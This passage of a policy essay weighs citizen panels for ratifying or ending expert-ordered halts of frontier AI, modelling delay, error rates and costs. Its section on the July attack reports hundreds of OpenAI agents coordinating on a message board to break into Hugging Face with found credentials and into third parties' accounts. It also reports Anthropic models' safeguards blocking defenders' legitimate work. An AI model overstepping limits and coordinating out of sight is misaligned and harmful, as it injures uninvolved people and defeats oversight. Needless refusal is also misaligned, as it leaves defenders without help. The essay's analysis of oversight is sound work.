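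Uneven recruitment is a worse problem than small size, because a bigger panel doesn't fix it. In *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, Germann gives small size and uneven response to invitations as the two reasons why real panels are unlikely to be fully representative. Suppose that supporters of the halt are 45% of the public and are one and a half times as likely as everyone else to accept an invitation. They would then make up about 55% of the volunteers. A panel of 100 drawn from those volunteers would back the halt, against the view of most of the public, about 82% of the time, and a panel of 1,000 would do so more than 99.9% of the time. The Irish assembly shows that a bias of this size can happen, because opponents of abortion reform made up a far smaller share of the assembly than of the country.

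Outsiders can't check a panel against the informed public, because no whole country has ever gone through the same hearings. But they could see the effect of chance if organisers drew ten separate panels of 100 and gave each the same question. If 45% of the informed public supported a halt, probably one or two of the ten panels would back it, which would show that the result was fairly solid. If the panels split six to four, the public would have reason not to rely on any one of them. Separate panels would also prevent one forceful group from swaying all 1,000 members, as could happen in a single large assembly. This approach would suit setting the terms in advance better than reviewing a particular halt, when ten times as many people might see secret evidence.

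## How much delay a panel adds, and who bears it

A second panel after a close vote, or ten panels at once, would make a verdict on a halt more reliable but would also take longer. That delay may harm people outside the laboratory if the AI system is dangerous, and it harms the developer and its customers if the system is not.

### From the decision to the verdict

The table counts months from the public decision to hold each panel. For South Australia, it counts from the royal commission's final report, which led directly to the consultation.

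| Case | Start | First session | Verdict | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, reactors | July 2017 | 2 months | 3 months | 3 months (cabinet accepts) |
| South Australia, nuclear waste | May 2016 | under 2 months | 6 months | 6 months (reply to the commission) |
| Ireland, abortion | July 2016 | 3 months | 9 months | 22 months (referendum) |
| France, climate | April 2019 | 5 months | 14 months | 27 months (climate law) |
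| United Kingdom, climate | June 2019 | 7 months | 15 months | 27 months (full reply) |
| Global Citizens' Assembly | September 2024 | 16 months | 18 months | no duty to act |

The members spent little of this time in session. The South Korean panel met on four days, the second South Australian jury on six, and the British assembly over six weekends. In South Korea, 95 days passed between the prime minister's directive and the announcement of the result. The members did not meet for the first 61 days, because the committee had to write its rules, phone 20,000 people and mediate the dispute over the briefing book. The result was announced 34 days later.

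In the slow cases, politicians caused about half of the delay. Ireland took 13 months to go from the Assembly's vote to the referendum, France took 13 months to go from the convention's vote to a law, and British ministers took a year to reply in full. A law on halts could remove that half by making the panel's verdict take effect on a fixed day.

Most of these governments were in no great hurry, but South Korea was, because KHNP expected the idle site to cost about 1.1 billion won ($1 million) a day. The three months South Korea took are probably the best guide to how long a panel on a halted AI system would take if nobody had prepared for one.

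### Panels that take days or weeks

Some panels finish much sooner. From 2010, Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review had groups of about 20 to 24 voters, chosen by lot, spend four or five days examining a proposal on the upcoming ballot. Each group wrote a page of findings and arguments, which the state printed in its voter pamphlet. The reviews could be quick because the text of the proposal was already fixed, both campaigns had their arguments ready, and the organisers knew the election date months ahead. The whole electorate then voted, so a poor review did limited damage. By contrast, experts could call for an AI halt at any time, and the panel's vote might settle the matter.

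The Ada Lovelace Institute tried a rapid online version in the spring of 2020, when the British government was planning a contact-tracing app for Covid-19. About 30 members of the public discussed such technologies over roughly three weeks. The Institute did not publish its findings until August, after the government had abandoned its first design for the app in June.

In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents took three weekends to consider how their local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they put in more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Each resident's hours would fit into one working week.

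Taiwan ran a larger exercise in 2024. Its government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated fakes, and then chose 447 people to match the population. They met online in 45 groups of ten. According to Tang, the digital minister at the time, a member had to convince the other nine before an idea went any further. Language models combined the groups' ideas, which Tang estimates would usually take human facilitators about a week.

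None of these groups had to weigh disputed evidence while a company's lawyers contested every step, so a panel reviewing a halt would probably need more than 25 hours, though not several months.

### The July attack as a yardstick

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face faster than any panel could have met. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and designed an upload that made the company's server share unrelated files, and within hours hundreds of other agents were using it.

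People reacted much more slowly. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, a week after the attack had ended.

No panel caused that delay, and no expert ruling could have stopped the attack, which was over before OpenAI knew about it. But the company then had to decide which research could continue. If experts had called for a halt on 20 July and it had needed a panel's approval, a panel as fast as South Korea's would have given its result on 23 October. By then OpenAI had announced that Astra met the company's Critical threshold, and a research model had reached the internet through a configuration error.

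The South Korean process also took more than 4,500 times as long as the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows its staff to rule out a false alarm.

This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because a halt would last for some time anyway. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, 39 days after it found that its agents were responsible. If a trained panel had been ready on 20 July and had taken 34 days, as the South Korean members did, it would have voted on 23 August. The laboratory was not yet ready to restart the run, so the panel would have added no delay. A panel adds delay only when it takes longer than the engineers fixing the problem or the testers repeating the experiment.

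### How far AI moves during the wait

AI systems also improve while a panel deliberates. One rough measure is the length of the tasks they can complete, meaning the time a skilled person would need for the same work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this length doubles roughly every four months, and the UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar estimate in 2026. If *T* is the wait and *D* the doubling time, task length grows during the wait by a factor of

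2^(*T*/*D*).

The table shows this for a doubling time of four months, with a faster and a slower rate for comparison.

| Wait | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.11 times | 1.08 times | 1.05 times |
| Three months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Six months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Eighteen months | 64 times | 23 times | 6 times |

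A two-week review would hardly matter on this measure at any of these rates. An eighteen-month review would matter a great deal, but how much depends heavily on the doubling time, which nobody knows exactly. METR, which produces the best-known series, considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that length. The trend may also be getting steeper. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

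Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model that can do tasks 1.7 times as long might be no better at breaking into a hospital, or it might have gained the one skill it lacked to do so. Laboratories also release new models at intervals, so a particular fortnight could bring no change or a large one.

Under prior ratification, the growth factor applies to the disputed system itself, which may improve before the panel votes. Under an interim halt, the factor measures how far the laboratory's rivals might get ahead.

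### Waiting for the vote, or stopping first

Let *q* be the chance that the experts' ruling is right, *h* the expected harm for each day that a dangerous system keeps running, and *c* the daily cost of a false alarm. If the panel takes *T* days, prior ratification costs *qhT* on average, because the system runs on and may be dangerous. An interim halt costs (1 − *q*)*cT*, because the work stops and the alarm may be false. Stopping first is therefore cheaper when

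*h*/*c* > (1 − *q*)/*q*.

If one ruling in five is right, *q* is 0.2 and the threshold is 4. Stopping first is then better if a day of real danger does more than four times as much damage as a day of needless halt. The threshold is 1 at *q* = 0.5 and 19 at *q* = 0.05.

The length of the wait, *T*, has dropped out. A shorter wait makes both options cheaper without changing which is better.

This inequality is also the rule for deciding whether to halt at all, with losses counted per day. Experts who order a halt only when the chance of danger is above *C*/(*C* + *H*) have therefore already met the condition for stopping first, if their estimates are right. Anyone who wants citizens to ratify a halt before it begins has to believe that the experts overestimate the danger or underestimate the losses from a halt. In the earlier example, citizens accepted nine false alarms for each real danger,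 and the experts put the chance of danger at 30%. Waiting for ratification would be better only if the true chance were below 10%, so the experts would have to be overstating it more than threefold.

The daily harms may not stay constant, however. If *h* grew in step with task length, waiting three months would do about 1.3 times as much harm as the formula gives, and waiting eighteen months nearly seven times as much. That assumption is a guess, but it favours stopping first when a panel is slow. The harm from a false alarm could grow as well. Dario Amodei argues that even six weeks is "substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A laboratory might lose little in the first week of a halt but lose its lead in the third month.

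Some harm is also irreversible, such as the theft of a model, whereas a halted laboratory can usually resume training from a saved copy. OpenAI did something similar with the unreleased prototype that drove the July attack. It "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

### The panel's own mistakes

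Even a careful panel will sometimes prolong a halt based on a false alarm or end a justified one, because of an unlucky draw of members or uneven recruitment. Let *e* be the chance of a mistake in either direction. Because *e* is the same whether the halt starts before or after the panel's vote, it matters only for deciding whether the panel should have the power to end a halt at all, not for choosing between the two designs.

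A panel that can end a halt will stop most false alarms and also release some dangerous systems. If the daily costs stay the same after the vote, and the consequences last equally long either way, this is a good trade only when

*h*/*c* < (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)/(*qe*).

If *q* and *e* are both 0.2, the limit is 16. A similar calculation shows when it would be better to ignore the experts altogether.

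| Daily harm compared with the daily cost of a false alarm (*h*/*c*) | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | No halt, whatever the experts rule |
| 1 to 4 | Prior ratification |
| 4 to 16 | Interim halt, with a panel that can end it |
| Above 16 | Halt that the panel cannot end |

If the panel were no better than a coin toss, the two middle rows would disappear, because its verdict would carry no information. If it were wrong only one time in ten, the upper limit would rise from 16 to 36. The limit would also be higher if the experts could quickly order a new halt after a mistaken release. No expert body has a record of halt rulings from which to estimate *q*, so the table isn't enough to choose a design. But it shows that people who think the harm could be hundreds of times worse than a false alarm have a reason to oppose any panel that can end a halt, even a fairly accurate one.

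Hurrying the members would probably increase the panel's error rate, *e*. If a danger is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, *q* is still 0.2 and the verdict stands for a year, cutting *e* by one percentage point would justify about 13 extra days of interim halt, but only about five extra days of prior ratification. An interim halt therefore gives the members more time to be careful than they would have if the system were still running.

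### Who pays while citizens deliberate

Under prior ratification, the people at risk during the wait may have no connection to the laboratory. OpenAI's models broke into four accounts on four public services in July, and the owners of those accounts hadn't agreed to take part in a test.

An interim halt first hurts the developer, its customers and anyone waiting for something the system might produce, while rivals gain. A large company may be able to withstand the delay for a while. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. But Anthropic chose the delay and its timing, and newly listed shares can jump for many reasons. A small developer with a few months' cash might not survive a halt of the same length, even if the panel found in its favour.

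A halt could also hurt people who defend computer systems. During the July attack, Hugging Face's staff first tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. The staff switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company. A halt on the most capable model could leave defenders in the same position, and it couldn't stop attackers from using open models they had already downloaded.

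The government could compensate developers for false alarms, which would spread the cost among taxpayers. But officials would seldom know which halts had been false alarms. If they paid for every halt, they would reward companies for building dangerous systems.

A narrower halt might reduce the burden more fairly. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's production settings, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. If outside testers confirmed such a result for a disputed system, the experts could stop its use in research and leave the consumer version running. This would remove much of the danger with far less disruption. However, the finding is OpenAI's own. A developer would also always have a reason to argue that the danger is limited to the setting it can do without.

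### Shortening the wait

Since nearly two thirds of the South Korean process came before the first session, preparation could save a lot of time without shortening the hearings. An earlier assembly could set the acceptable ratio of false alarms, the order of the ballots, the rules for choosing witnesses and the majority required. But rules made in advance go out of date. If the length of tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months, a rule written a year before a halt would apply to systems that can do tasks eight times as long. The people who wrote it would not have seen the case either. The panel would need permission to depart from the rule, and arguments about when to do so would use up some of the time saved.

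A standing pool would save more time. The organisers could keep perhaps 300 people on call, already recruited, vetted and familiar with the basics, and draw a panel of 100 from them when experts ordered a halt. But people who can set aside their other commitments within a week aren't typical of the public. Nurses on shifts, single parents and the self-employed would decline more often, and a panel could meet its quotas for age and sex and still have too few of them. If ten of the 100 seats were reserved for a group whose members could come only one time in five, the pool would need 50 of them just to fill those seats on average.

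The pool would also shrink and change. Ireland had to replace 53 members of a 99-member assembly in under two years. People who stayed on call for a long time might follow AI news closely and arrive with firm opinions, and lobbyists would have years to find out who they were. One-year terms and keeping names secret would reduce both problems, but the organisers would have to train new members every year, even though a halt might never happen.

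The panel could also work while the developer has to wait anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to keep a model from building its own successor without human intervention, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A panel drawn from a standing pool could finish within 60 days at the South Korean members' pace, so it wouldn't further delay using the model to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Only a review as short as Oregon's would fit into that.

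Online sessions save travel and let members meet on weekday evenings. Landemore proposes to begin her global consultation online because she thinks no other format is fast enough. She points out that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But those users talked only to a machine and never had to answer an opponent. A real panel meeting online would keep more of the debate between members, though the 2021 Global Assembly shows how much a member can miss when a call drops. Members also couldn't safely view secret evidence at home, because nobody can check who else is looking at the screen. The organisers could instead link secure rooms in several cities by video, which would still avoid most of the travel.

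AI could take over some of the organisers' work. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* distinguishes tasks by what members lose when a machine does them. They lose almost nothing when it handles transcription, translation and scheduling. A first summary or a filtered list of questions does some of their thinking for them, but they can still challenge it. Handing over facilitation, or the work of making sense of the discussion, removes the activity that makes it a deliberation. Taiwan's use of models to combine ideas from 45 rooms is close to that line, since someone has to decide which ideas belong together. For an assembly on halting AI, organisers would have to weigh the time saved against the suspicion that AI had shaped the verdict.

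An expiry date is the simplest protection against a slow panel. The interim halt would end after, say, 60 days unless the panel confirmed it, which would limit the harm from a false alarm. But a developer could stall by handing over its files late, challenging every witness or walking out, as the South Korean civic groups did, and then restart when the time ran out. The law could add a day to the limit for each day that the developer withheld evidence. If the halt instead continued until the panel ended it, the experts could protect a weak ruling by stalling, and the same remedy would have to apply to them.

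### Temporary halts that last

Another objection to an interim halt is that temporary measures become permanent. Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and parliament has extended it several times since because politicians found it easier to renew the ban than to let it expire. By contrast, the United States imposed a six-month ban on deep-water drilling after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico but lifted it several weeks early. Oil companies and the Gulf states had pressed hard for a restart, while few Swiss farmers badly wanted to plant the crops. A halted frontier laboratory would probably press for a restart as the oil companies did. The risk of a permanent halt is greater for a small developer, or for a line of research that nobody has yet turned into a product.

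Officials have a reason to let a halt continue too long. An official who ends one will be blamed if an accident follows, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if the halt hadn't delayed a drug. Citizens chosen by lot have no government career to protect, so they may be more willing to end a halt that was a false alarm.

The law could take advantage of this by requiring a new panel to confirm the halt every six months, so that no panel would be defending its own earlier vote. But each review would be another chance to release a dangerous system by mistake. If every panel were wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a false alarm would survive three reviews less than 1% of the time, but a justified halt would survive them only about half the time. Later panels would need to hear what had changed since the last vote, and the experts would need the power to order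 a new halt on new evidence.
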